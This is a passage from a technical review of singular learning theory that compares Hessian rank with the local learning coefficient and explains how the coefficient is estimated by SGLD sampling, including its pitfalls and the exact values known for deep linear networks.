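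The bounds are tighter when fewer eigenvalues are zero. With a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 990,000, λ lies between 495,000 and 497,500. With rank 1,000, it lies between 500 and 250,250.

The exponents of separate parts of a loss add, so λ is r/2 plus the exponent of R. Muta and Imaizumi calculate a case where R matters. Their linear network has three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and 26 weights. It has to copy its first input to its first output and return zero on the other outputs, which takes only one hidden unit. At one minimum, the spare unit has an outgoing weight but no incoming ones. The rank there is 14 and λ is 7, exactly half the rank. At another minimum, all the spare unit's weights are zero. The rank there is only 12, but λ is still 7, one more than half the rank.

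The missing 1 comes from the spare unit. Its effect on the outputs is a product of incoming and outgoing weights, so its effect on the loss is of fourth order and does not appear in the Hessian. This part of the loss behaves like ‖a‖²‖b‖², where a holds the nine outgoing weights and b the two incoming ones. Its exponent is the smaller of 9/2 and 2/2, which gives λ = 6 + 1. The minimum with the spare unit looks simpler than the other one when measured by Hessian rank, but the two are equally complex when measured by λ.

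### Spectra of trained networks

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that trained networks have a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers far above it. Adding parameters only enlarged the bulk, while changing the data affected only the outliers. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) extended these measurements to models with tens of millions of parameters, and argued that the tiny eigenvalues together account for a non-trivial share of the Hessian's overall magnitude.

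For larger models, the Hessian is too big to write out. With 150 million parameters, it has more than 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers multiply it by random vectors, which needs only gradients, and reconstruct the distribution of eigenvalues from the results. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) does this for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters, using the difference between the gradients at two nearby points to approximate each product. The typical error is around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. Errors of that size make it impossible to tell a zero eigenvalue from a very small one.

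In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) resolved the spectrum of one 150-million-parameter language model in finer detail, over six orders of magnitude. They often found a head of large eigenvalues, whose size depends on the vocabulary, followed by a tail that falls off as a power law. A power law has no gap at which to stop counting eigenvalues, so one cannot read the rank in the bounds above off such a spectrum.

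The reason most Hessian eigenvalues lie near zero matters for λ, because directions with zero eigenvalues can contribute different amounts to it. If an eigenvalue is zero because of an exact continuous symmetry of the network, the loss is constant along a curve and the direction adds nothing to λ. The y direction in x² + y⁴ also has a zero eigenvalue at the minimum, but it adds 1/4 because the loss grows quartically along it.

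Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, attribute the near-zero eigenvalues to symmetries that hold only approximately. They start with a two-layer linear network, W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the network has 460 weights, and these symmetries produce 400 zero eigenvalues, leaving 60 positive ones.

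They then introduce the ReLU gradually, by multiplying negative signals by 1 − s. At s = 0 the network is linear, and at s = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU network. They compute the Hessian at a known global minimum, where the network has the same weights as the one that generated its training outputs. The 20 symmetries that each rescale one hidden unit hold for every s, so their eigenvalues stay at zero. The other 380 eigenvalues rise in proportion to s², and all but three of them remain small even at s = 1. Their eigenvectors still lie almost entirely within the space of the linear network's symmetries.

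For any s above zero, only the 20 rescaling directions are exactly flat, so λ is 440/2 = 220. In the linear network, λ is 60/2 = 30. λ jumps even though the loss changes only slightly, so in practice the number of directions that count as flat depends on scale.

Kühn and Rosenow also tested the idea on a network with 410,880 weights trained to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10. They rescaled the inputs to vary substantially in only 100 directions. The ten class probabilities leave nine free outputs, so a linear version of the network should have 900 strongly curved directions. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the real network's Hessian covered about 95 per cent of that 900-dimensional space, so the remaining directions, roughly 400,000, must lie almost entirely in its complement. Most of the complement consists of symmetries of the linear network, but about 27,000 of its dimensions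 affect only the network's response to the input variation that the rescaling had suppressed. The network reached only 53 per cent test accuracy, and the boundary between the two groups of directions was less sharp with the original inputs.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) explains the bulk of small eigenvalues differently. Sagun and colleagues attributed it partly to the fact that a network with more parameters than examples must have some zero eigenvalues. Arjevani points out that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and also in the population loss. The rescaling and permutation symmetries of the trained weights do not explain it either. In one of Arjevani's ReLU networks, the weights have only trivial symmetry of that kind, but many eigenvalues coincide. Arjevani instead derives the bulk from a nearby, more symmetric configuration, reached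 by slightly altering the architecture or the data. The two accounts choose different reference networks, but both trace the small eigenvalues to ones that are exactly zero in the reference network. λ also depends on the higher-order terms in those directions, which neither account determines.

### Rescaling the weights

Even exact eigenvalues depend on how the network is parameterized. Dinh and colleagues had already shown that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the curvature at a minimum without changing the function the network computes.

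For example, suppose the two-weight unit v · max(0, ux) has the loss (uv − 6)². The minima lie on the curve uv = 6, and at each of them the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue and one equal to 2(u² + v²). The positive eigenvalue is 26 at u = 2, v = 3 and about 180,000 at u = 0.02, v = 300. The low-loss strip is about 83 times narrower at the second point, although the network computes the same function at both points.

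In general, rescaling turns H into DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive factors. Dinh and colleagues prove that a suitable D makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of any nonzero Hessian at a minimum arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, they can do this to many eigenvalues at once. Rescaling can also inflate another common measure of sharpness, the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. They acknowledge that minima that generalise well tend to be flatter in experiments, but conclude that flatness cannot explain generalisation unless one also specifies the parametrisation.

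Like λ and the multiplicity, the Hessian's rank does not change under rescaling, because multiplying a matrix on either side by an invertible matrix preserves its rank. In the example, the rank is 1 at both points. At a minimum, the rank also stays the same under any other smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Where the slope is not zero, it adds a term to the transformed Hessian, which can change the rank.

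The objection rules out sharpness as a measure of the function itself, but it gives no reason to prefer λ to the rank. The case for λ depends on minima where the higher-order terms matter. Invariance is also only a basic requirement, and does not show that λ or the rank predicts how well a network generalises.

### Counting parameters instead

Ege Erdil accepts that degeneracy matters but doubts that algebraic geometry is needed to understand it. In the online post *My impression of singular learning theory*, Erdil treats parameters as numbers with finitely many digits, so a network has finitely many possible settings. A function is then simple if many of these settings compute it. Under an idealised model of training, such functions are more likely to be learned, and Erdil thinks this is enough to explain why networks favour simple functions. The learning coefficient seems to be the same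 count made for continuous parameters, where counting is harder.

One reply in the discussion was that the volume definition of the exponent is nearly the same as Erdil's and can be written down using only calculus. Resolution of singularities is used to calculate the exponent's value.

Another reply considered sets of minima that cross, using the example loss a²b², which is like that of the two-weight unit when the function to learn is zero. All the minima compute the zero function, so counting settings per function cannot distinguish them, but measuring volume can, because low-loss points are denser near the crossing. Erdil answered that a count on a grid shows the same clustering if one also groups nearly equal functions, and asked why it matters which of several equivalent settings training reaches.

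The low-loss region clusters around the crossing, but the clustering is weak at ordinary tolerances. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, a smaller square around the crossing, with sides a tenth as long, covers 1 per cent of the total area. It contains 18 per cent of the low-loss area at a tolerance of 0.0001, 55 per cent at 10⁻⁸, and 76 per cent at 10⁻¹⁶. This share tends to 100 per cent as the tolerance shrinks, but only logarithmically.

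Erdil still has doubts about the limit of unlimited data and infinitely fine resolution. Erdil argues that if the exact shape of the loss near a singularity were essential, networks should have generalised worse as engineers moved to less precise numbers, and they did not. This is a serious objection to relying on the limit, but it does not support using the Hessian. Counting the low-loss points of x² + y⁴ on a fine enough grid also gives an exponent of 3/4. Erdil's own rough estimate from the Hessian's rank treats the flat directions as cubic and would give 5/6.

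The crossing matters more when the network computes different functions at nearby minima, because which minimum is favoured then affects its behaviour on new inputs. As the commenter who raised the example suggested, a loss measured on a limited set of inputs can have such minima.

### When the Hessian is enough

The Hessian gives the right exponent when the remainder R is zero. The minima near w₀ then form a smooth surface M of dimension d − r, and the loss has ordinary curvature in every direction that leaves it. Lau and colleagues call this a very benign type of degeneracy. In this case λ = r/2, and the volume is approximately

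V(ε) ≈ v_r (2ε)^(r/2) ∫_M dS / √(h₁ · … · h_r)

The product contains only the positive eigenvalues, and the integral runs over the part of M inside the ball. For the loss (uv − 6)² between u = 1 and u = U, the formula gives 2√ε ln U, which is the area of the strip around the curve uv = 6. The formula needs no damping constant.

Mathematicians have proved that some networks meet this condition. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that when a wide enough network has more parameters than training examples, the settings with zero training loss usually form a smooth surface. Its dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of examples. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) adds that under squared error, the Hessian at such a point has exactly one positive eigenvalue per example. With n examples, the exponent of the training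 loss is therefore n/2 at every such minimum, regardless of what the network computes on other inputs, so comparing solutions requires the population loss.

For that loss, *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* (2021) treats a ReLU network with one input and H hidden units that learns a piecewise linear function. The network has 3H + 1 parameters, and part of its set of minima is a smooth surface of dimension H + 1 on which the Hessian has the largest possible rank. On that part λ is H, compared with (3H + 1)/2 for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

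Even where minima cross, the Hessian gives accurate results far enough from the crossing. For the loss a²b², the curvature at the point (k, 0) gives the correct width of the low-loss strip as long as the tolerance is far below k⁴, which is 0.0001 when k = 0.1.

Quadratic approximations can also be accurate for a different purpose, predicting the next stretch of training. Meterez and colleagues replaced their language model's loss with a quadratic approximation at various points in training and continued training from there. At a batch size of 64, the approximation made 90 per cent of the way through training predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for a further 8.4 per cent of the training budget. The one made halfway through failed almost immediately. They used only the part of the Hessian that cannot have negative eigenvalues, and they tested the approximation along the path of training,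 whereas a volume depends on all directions.

Checking that R is zero for a trained network would mean comparing the rank with the dimension of the set of minima, and neither is easy to measure. Muta and Imaizumi instead use λ to bound the rank, which cannot exceed 2λ. They tested this on small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The eigenvalues decreased too gradually to show a cut-off, but the number of large ones was roughly at most twice the λ estimated by sampling. The theorem guarantees the bound only for the true λ, so a cut-off based on the estimate depends on how accurate the sampling is.

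## Estimating the exponent by sampling around a trained network

Researchers know λ exactly for only a few families of networks, and the Hessian determines it only in special cases. For other networks, they estimate λ by perturbing the trained weights at random and recording how much the loss rises.

### From volume to average loss

Measuring the low-loss region by counting the random points that land in it is impractical in high dimensions, because almost none do. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and its low-loss region is a box 99 per cent as wide as the surrounding space in every direction. The box fills 0.99^1,000,000 of that space, or about one part in 10^4,365. Sampling only inside the region leads to the same problem. The exponent λ could in principle be estimated from the share of the region's points that also satisfy half the tolerance, but that share is about 2^(−λ),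 which for λ = 1,000 is one in 10^301.

The average loss of nearby points depends on the same exponent and is much easier to measure. Imagine a random process that visits each point near a minimum w₀ with probability proportional to exp(−t/T), where t is the point's excess loss and T is a temperature. Raising T makes high losses more common. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the points with excess loss between t and t + dt have volume V′(t) dt, which is proportional to t^(λ−1) dt. The average excess loss is therefore

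∫ t · t^(λ−1) e^(−t/T) dt / ∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−t/T) dt = T · Γ(λ + 1)/Γ(λ) = λT

Dividing the average excess loss by the temperature gives λ, and the unknown constant c cancels.

Each direction in which the loss has ordinary curvature contributes T/2, and each direction in which it grows as the fourth power contributes T/4. The loss x² + y⁴ therefore gives 3T/4, which matches its exponent of 3/4. In physics, the rate at which a system's energy rises with temperature is its heat capacity. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) identify λ with the specific heat at low temperature.

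The same integrals give a standard deviation of √λ · T for the excess loss. With λ = 1,000, nearly all sampled points have an excess loss within 10 per cent of 1,000T. The process therefore explores a tolerance of about λT, not T.

### The estimator

Let w* be the trained weights, which may or may not be a minimum. Lau and colleagues define the estimated LLC as

λ̂ = nβ · (average L_n(w) over the sampled points − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

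The sampled points follow a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)), confined to the neighbourhood of w*. Its temperature is T = 1/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

With n = 1,000,000 examples, log n is 13.8, β is 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000. If the training loss is 0.0500 at the centre and averages 0.0638 over the sampled points, λ̂ is 72,000 times the difference of 0.0138, or about 1,000. An error of only 0.0001 in either loss changes λ̂ by about 7.

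The choice of β comes from a 2013 paper by Watanabe, which the guide *learning coefficient estimation the details* describes as the foundation of current methods. With β = 1, the sampled points would follow the ordinary posterior, where random differences between the training loss and the population loss can affect the result as much as λ does. At β = 1/log n, n times the average excess loss is about λ log n, while the random part grows only like √(λ log n). Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, note that the estimate's remaining error is of order 1/√log n, so going from a million examples to a trillion reduces it by a factor of only √2. The error also grows only like √λ, so it is smaller relative to λ when λ is large.

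A multiplicity m above one adds a downward bias to the estimate λ̂. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives that λ̂ is approximately λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ). For the loss a²b², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the formula gives about 0.41 at nβ = 72,000. One can reduce the bias by estimating at several temperatures, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolating to zero.

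In practice, many researchers tune nβ. The example code in DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, documentation for a widely used software package, sets it to 30. That makes the temperature 2,400 times higher than in the example above, so λ̂ describes a far larger tolerance and may not be close to λ.

### The algorithm

Confining a sampler to a ball is awkward, so Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a pull towards w*. They sample from

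p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is the strength of the pull. They conjecture that this change leaves the exponent alone under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It works as follows.

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a batch of examples, compute the loss on the batch and its gradient, and record the loss.
3. Update the weights by w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η · ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh standard normal number for each weight.
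4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Discard the early part of the record, called the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing from its value at w*.
6. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The gradient moves the weights downhill and the noise scatters them. For small steps with exact gradients, the two balance so that the points follow p(w).

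SGLD computes each gradient on a batch, so a step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, whereas an exact gradient requires a pass over all n examples. Using batches removes any formal guarantee that the sampling is unbiased. Furman and Lau compared SGLD in batches of 32 with a sampler that used full gradients and corrected for numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones.

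Researchers usually run the sampler several times from the same w*, with different noise in each run, or chain, and average the results. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* gives four to eight chains as typical, each with 200 to 1,000 draws after a burn-in of 100 to 500 steps. Disagreement between chains is a sign of sampling noise, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, because all the chains start at the same point and may all have stopped too early.

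### What goes wrong with each setting

One can calculate how each setting affects the contribution to λ̂ from a single direction with curvature h, where the loss is ½hx². This contribution should be 1/2. The table gives its value when one setting is wrong and the others are ideal.

| Problem | Contribution of one direction |
|---|---|
| Step size η too large | ½ / (1 − ηnβh/4) |
| Pull γ too strong | ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ) |
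| Chain of k steps too short | ½ · (1 − e^(−ηnβhk)) |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. Too large a step makes the weights overshoot in sharply curved directions, which raises the estimate. Once ηnβh reaches 4, each overshoot is at least as large as the last and the chain diverges. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tested the effect on the loss u², whose exponent is 1/2, and measured averages of 0.528 and 0.555 at two step sizes where the formula gives 0.526 and 0.556. Too small a step lowers the estimate, because the chain ends before the loss has finished rising.

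Lau and colleagues choose the step size using the acceptance probability from exact samplers, which accept each step with a probability that falls as the numerical error grows. They compute this probability for a fraction of the steps, such as one in twenty, but don't reject any. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps are too large, and if it is higher, larger steps would save computation.

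The sharpest direction limits the step size, and the flattest ones determine how long the chain must be. In trained networks, curvature varies by many orders of magnitude across directions, so no single step size suits them all. Urdshals and colleagues therefore use a preconditioned version of SGLD, which gives each weight its own step size based on the recent size of its gradients. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) estimated the LLCs of attention heads in a small language model and found that preconditioning also made failures easier to notice. When the step was too large, the preconditioned sampler returned invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

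**Strength of the pull.** With too weak a pull, the weights can drift into the neighbourhood of another minimum. With too strong a pull, the samples reflect the pull more than the loss. For a quadratic loss, adding up the contributions in the table gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ h_i / (h_i + γ/(nβ))

This is half of MacKay's effective dimension, with γ/(nβ) as the arbitrary damping constant δ. With γ = 1, that constant is about 0.000014 at nβ = 72,000 and 0.033 at nβ = 30. Sampling also accounts for higher-order terms in the loss, which a damped Hessian leaves out.

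*A Basin-Selection Perspective* reports that estimates for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude as the pull γ and the step size changed, with a log-linear relationship between λ̂ and γ. It recommends raising nβ to keep the samples local before using a pull at all. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10.

If the sampling chain is too short, the estimate will be too low. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the recorded loss is flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

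Their own experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, show how demanding this is. They used chains of 3,000 steps with η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. According to the table, a direction with curvature 1 reaches 94 per cent of its full contribution by the end of such a chain, but a direction with curvature 0.1 reaches only 24 per cent, and one with curvature 0.01 only 3 per cent. At this step size the pull would need millions of steps to restrain a flat direction, so over 3,000 steps the samples stay local mainly because noise moves each weight by only about 0.02. Estimates from such chains can still be useful, but they largely leave out the flatter directions.

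Even a flat record does not prove that the chain has sampled p(w) correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that networks with degenerate minima can exceed it. For the loss x⁴, the gradient grows as x³, so with any fixed step size, a step from far enough away lands farther from the minimum than it started. Chains that start at a minimum and stay near it usually avoid regions where this happens, but no theorem covers this case. For Hitchcock and Hoogland, a central open question is what determines the region a chain explores in practice.

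An earlier release of DevInterp listed among its known issues that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a science".

### Negative estimates

The estimate λ̂ can be negative, although the true λ never is. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the exact estimator cannot be negative when w* is a local minimum of the training loss, because no nearby point has a lower loss. A negative value therefore means either that w* was not a local minimum or that the sampling went wrong, for example because the chain moved to a region of lower loss.

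Cai works out the case where w* lies on a slope. If the loss near w* is exactly linear with gradient g, the samples settle downhill from the centre and

λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a loss with a gradient of length 0.1 and no curvature gives λ̂ = −100. A real loss also has curvature, which adds a positive amount to the estimate. A positive estimate therefore does not show that the centre was a minimum, because the curvature may have raised the estimate by more than the slope lowered it.

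This matters for networks partway through training, which are rarely at a minimum. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and estimated the LLC after each epoch (one pass through the data). The average estimate was about −3,200 after the first epoch and became positive only after the ninth.

To avoid negative estimates, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the trained weights. Smaller steps and shorter chains risk exploring too little, and a stronger pull risks outweighing the loss. In their ResNet18 experiments, they removed negative and divergent runs by hand. They report that these runs were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars.

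### Refined coefficients

The LLC describes a whole network on its training data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines versions for part of a network or for other data. The weight-refined LLC divides the weights into a chosen group v and the rest, u, and holds u at its trained value u*. It is the exponent with which the volume of low-loss settings of v shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The data-refined LLC keeps all the weights free but measures the loss on a different data distribution, such as computer code instead of general text. The two refinements can be combined.

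Estimating a refined LLC requires only small changes to the algorithm. The sampler updates only the chosen weights and draws its batches from the chosen data.

The refined values of a network's parts do not add up to its LLC. In the two-weight unit with loss (uv − 6)², λ is 1/2 at u = 2, v = 3. If v stays at 3, the loss is (3u − 6)², so the exponent for u alone is 1/2. The exponent for v alone is also 1/2, so the sum is twice the LLC. For the loss a²b² at the crossing, the sum is smaller than the LLC. With b fixed at zero, the loss does not depend on a, so the exponent for a is zero. The exponent for b is also zero, but λ for the pair is 1/2. A refined value measures how precisely a group of weights must be set when the other weights are held fixed and cannot compensate.

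When the data changes, the definition requires the trained weights to be a minimum of the new loss as well, at least with respect to the chosen weights. Training on the original data does not ensure this, so slopes in the new loss can distort data-refined estimates in the way described above.

### Estimating from the variance

Subtracting L_n(w*) makes the estimate depend on the centre, and one can avoid this by using the spread of the losses instead of their average. The standard deviation of the excess loss is √λ · T, so its variance is λT² and

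λ = (nβ)² · variance of L_n(w) over the sampled points

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the variance, so the estimator doesn't need the loss at the centre. Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to λ as the amount of data grows, under the usual assumptions of the theory. An earlier method of Watanabe's compares the average loss at two temperatures, and Takio and Suzuki derive Imai's estimator from it by letting the temperatures approach each other. They found Imai's estimates highly variable. Their alternative replaces the loss at the centre with the training loss of predictions averaged over the posterior. It had lower bias and variance on a normal distribution and a mixture of Poisson distributions.

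In a neural network, batches create a larger problem because the loss varies from one batch to another even when the weights don't change. This noise mostly cancels in a long average, but it always increases a variance, which the formula then multiplies by (nβ)².

The Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), which Cai proposed in 2026, measures this noise and subtracts it. At each recorded point, SIVE computes the loss on N separate batches and takes the mean. The variance of these means from point to point includes both real changes in the loss and batch noise. Since the weights are the same for all N batches at a point, the variance s² among their losses comes from batch noise alone, and s²/N is the amount that remains in the mean. Subtracting the average of s²/N over the recorded points gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the noiseless loss along the chain. Cai proves this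 for any chain, converged or not, provided that the evaluation batches are independent of the ones that drive the sampler.

In a test on the loss u², Cai used nβ = 10,000 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each evaluation. After averaging 64 evaluations at each point, the remaining noise adds 10,000² × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to an estimate that should be about 0.55. The uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and the corrected one was 0.58. For u²v², the correction lowered the estimate from 6.68 to 0.43, close to the 0.42 that Cai calculated for that temperature and pull.

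The MNIST networks gave these averages:

| Epoch | From the average loss | From the variance, uncorrected | From the variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell and the corrected one rose in all five networks. When Cai repeated the comparison with four strengths of pull, the corrected estimate fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and pull.

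The correction matters, but the corrected number is not yet an LLC. If the volume law held at this temperature and the networks were at minima, the average and the variance would give the same λ. At epoch 100, the average gives 373 and the variance gives 228. A slope also adds to the variance, by +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ in the linear case, so the variance gives a positive value where the average gives a negative one. The late rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the variation that a linear loss would explain, so Cai presents SIVE as a diagnostic that depends on the strength of the pull. The experiment covers one type of network on one task.

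### Which estimates can be compared

Sampling estimates λ well in some networks where its true value is known, but for most networks it is unknown, so the estimate can't be checked. Lau and colleagues therefore rely on relative values for ResNet18. They tune the sampler once for each set of experiments, keep its settings fixed, and compare networks that differ in one respect, such as the learning rate used in training. Wang and colleagues likewise cannot guarantee the values they report for language models, but they have more confidence in the order. An attention head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true refined LLC too.

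The loss function must also be the same. For networks trained on different objectives, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) estimates the LLC of every model under one fixed loss.

Estimates made with the same settings can still rank two networks wrongly, because the settings may suit one network better than the other. Suppose minimum A has 100 directions of curvature 1 and minimum B has 150 directions of curvature 0.0001, with all other directions exactly flat. The true exponents are 50 and 75. With γ/(nβ) = 0.001, the formula for a quadratic loss gives estimates of 50 for A and 7 for B, which reverses the order. With a pull 100 times weaker and a long enough chain, the estimates are 50 and 68. A ranking that holds over a wide range of settings is therefore better evidence than one from a single setting.

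## Networks whose exponent is known, and how well sampling recovers it

Testing whether a sampler recovers λ requires networks whose λ is known. Deep linear networks are the largest family with known exact values, and the main tests of the estimator use them.

### Aoyagi's formula

A deep linear network has no nonlinear units. It multiplies its input by a series of matrices, y = W_L … W₂W₁x, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its loss is still singular, because many sets of matrices have the same product. Miki Aoyagi found the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024, then restated and extended the result in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025). The true function must be linear too, and its rank r must not exceed the width of any layer, as *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains.

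Let H₀, …, H_L be the widths of the layers from input to output, and let M_s = H_s − r be the spare width of layer s. Choose the ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest spare widths, where ℓ is such that their sum S is at least ℓ times the largest spare width chosen and less than ℓ times every spare width left out. Let a be the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. Then

λ = r(H₀ + H_L − r)/2 + [S² + a(ℓ − a)]/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ M_s²

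where the sum runs over the chosen layers. The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. The first term is half the number of directions in which a matrix of rank r can change while keeping that rank. The other terms are the exponent of a smaller network, with widths M_s, that has to output zero.

A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and six outputs has 39 weights. If the true function has rank 1, the spare widths are 3, 2, 2 and 5.

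1. Choosing only the two layers with spare width 2 gives ℓ = 1 and S = 4. This fails, because 4 is not less than the 3 left out.
2. Adding the layer with spare width 3 gives ℓ = 2 and S = 7. This works, because 7 is at least 2 × 3 and less than 2 × 5.
3. The first term is 1 × (4 + 6 − 1)/2 = 4.5.
4. The remainder a is 1, so the second term is (49 + 1)/8 = 6.25.
5. The third term is (9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4.25.

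So λ = 4.5 + 6.25 − 4.25 = 6.5, and the multiplicity is 2. A regular model with 39 parameters would have λ = 19.5. The deeper network has more weights but a smaller exponent than a single matrix from four inputs to six outputs, which has 24 weights and λ = 12. The formula also gives 7 for the 26-weight network that Muta and Imaizumi worked out.

Adding depth lowers λ only up to a point. If every layer has width 100 and the true function is zero, λ is 5,000 for one matrix, 3,750 for two and 2,525 for a hundred. Adding matrices beyond a hundred increases the number of weights but does not lower λ further.

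Aoyagi also shows that adding biases to the linear network raises λ by 1/2 for each output. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, only the differences between outputs matter. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions where each hidden unit stays either on or off, so the network is linear within each region. Applying the linear formula to each group of hidden units and adding the results then gives the exponent.

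The formula gives the smallest exponent among all the perfect solutions, and others can have larger ones. For example, if two 2 × 2 matrices W₁ and W₂ must multiply to zero, λ is 1.5 where both are zero. Where W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible, the loss grows quadratically in four directions, so λ is 2.

### Bounds and exact values from 2026

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth nonlinear units, at minima where some hidden units are spare and all their weights are zero. An earlier formula by Kurumadani covered only nonsingular minima, and its bounds were sometimes far above the known values.

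The new bound is computed from the coefficients in the power series of the spare units' combined output. Each coefficient has a degree, which is the power to which the input weights enter it. One counts coefficients from the lowest degree up, until their degrees sum to the number of input weights on the spare units or the count reaches the number of those units' output weights. The last coefficient may be counted as a fraction. Then 2λ is at most this count plus the rank of the Fisher matrix. High-degree coefficients add little because small input weights already keep them near zero.

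For example, suppose a network with one input, one output and ten hidden units has to learn the zero function. Its units use the swish function x/(1 + e^(−x)), whose power series contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The bound on λ comes from counting how many of these powers, taken in order, fit into a total of 10, the number of hidden units. The powers 1, 2 and 4 add up to 7, and the remaining 3 is half of the next power, 6, so the count is 3.5. The bound is half the count, so λ is at most 1.75, compared with 10 for a regular model with the same 20 weights.

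The bound agrees with exponents known from earlier work when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are two or more. For the two 2 × 2 matrices above, it gives λ ≤ 2 where both matrices are zero, while the exact value is 1.5.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two parameters. It uses the Newton polygon. Each term x^p y^q of the loss gives a point (p, q), and the polygon is the convex hull of everything above and to the right of these points. The diagonal p = q enters this shape at a point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates λ = 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the boundary is the line from (2, 0) to (0, 4), so δ = 4/3 and λ = 3/4, as before.

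The difficulty is finding suitable coordinates. The loss (x − y²)² has the same polygon boundary as x² + y⁴, but its exponent is 1/2. Substituting x + y² for x turns it into x², and the diagram then gives the correct exponent. In some cases the older method needed infinitely many such substitutions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify these cases, treat them separately and prove an upper bound on the number of steps. They apply the algorithm to networks that raise signals to a fixed power and use the same two weights in every layer, and find that λ can fall as layers are added.

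In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) calculate λ for one part of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. An attention head scores how relevant one position is to another using the product ABᵀ of two matrices, the queries and the keys, each of size d × k. Multiplying A by an invertible k × k matrix and adjusting B to compensate leaves the product unchanged, which frees k² directions. If the product has full rank k, the other directions have ordinary curvature and

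λ = (2dk − k²)/2

With d = 512 and k = 64, the block has 65,536 weights and λ is 30,720. If the true product has rank below k, the problem is the same as for a linear network with widths d, k and d. For rank 32, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 23,424 at the most degenerate solutions.

The calculation is for graph attention with every other weight frozen and with targets generated by a teacher network of the same form. It also assumes that every small change to the product ABᵀ alters the attention probabilities, which depends on the data and must be checked in each case. The paper also considers symmetries that relabel the nodes of the input graph. There are only finitely many relabellings, so they create no flat directions and leave λ unchanged.

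### Why a transformer has no known value

These results cover one hidden layer, two parameters or one block of weights. Resolving the singularities of a whole transformer's loss would be impractical.

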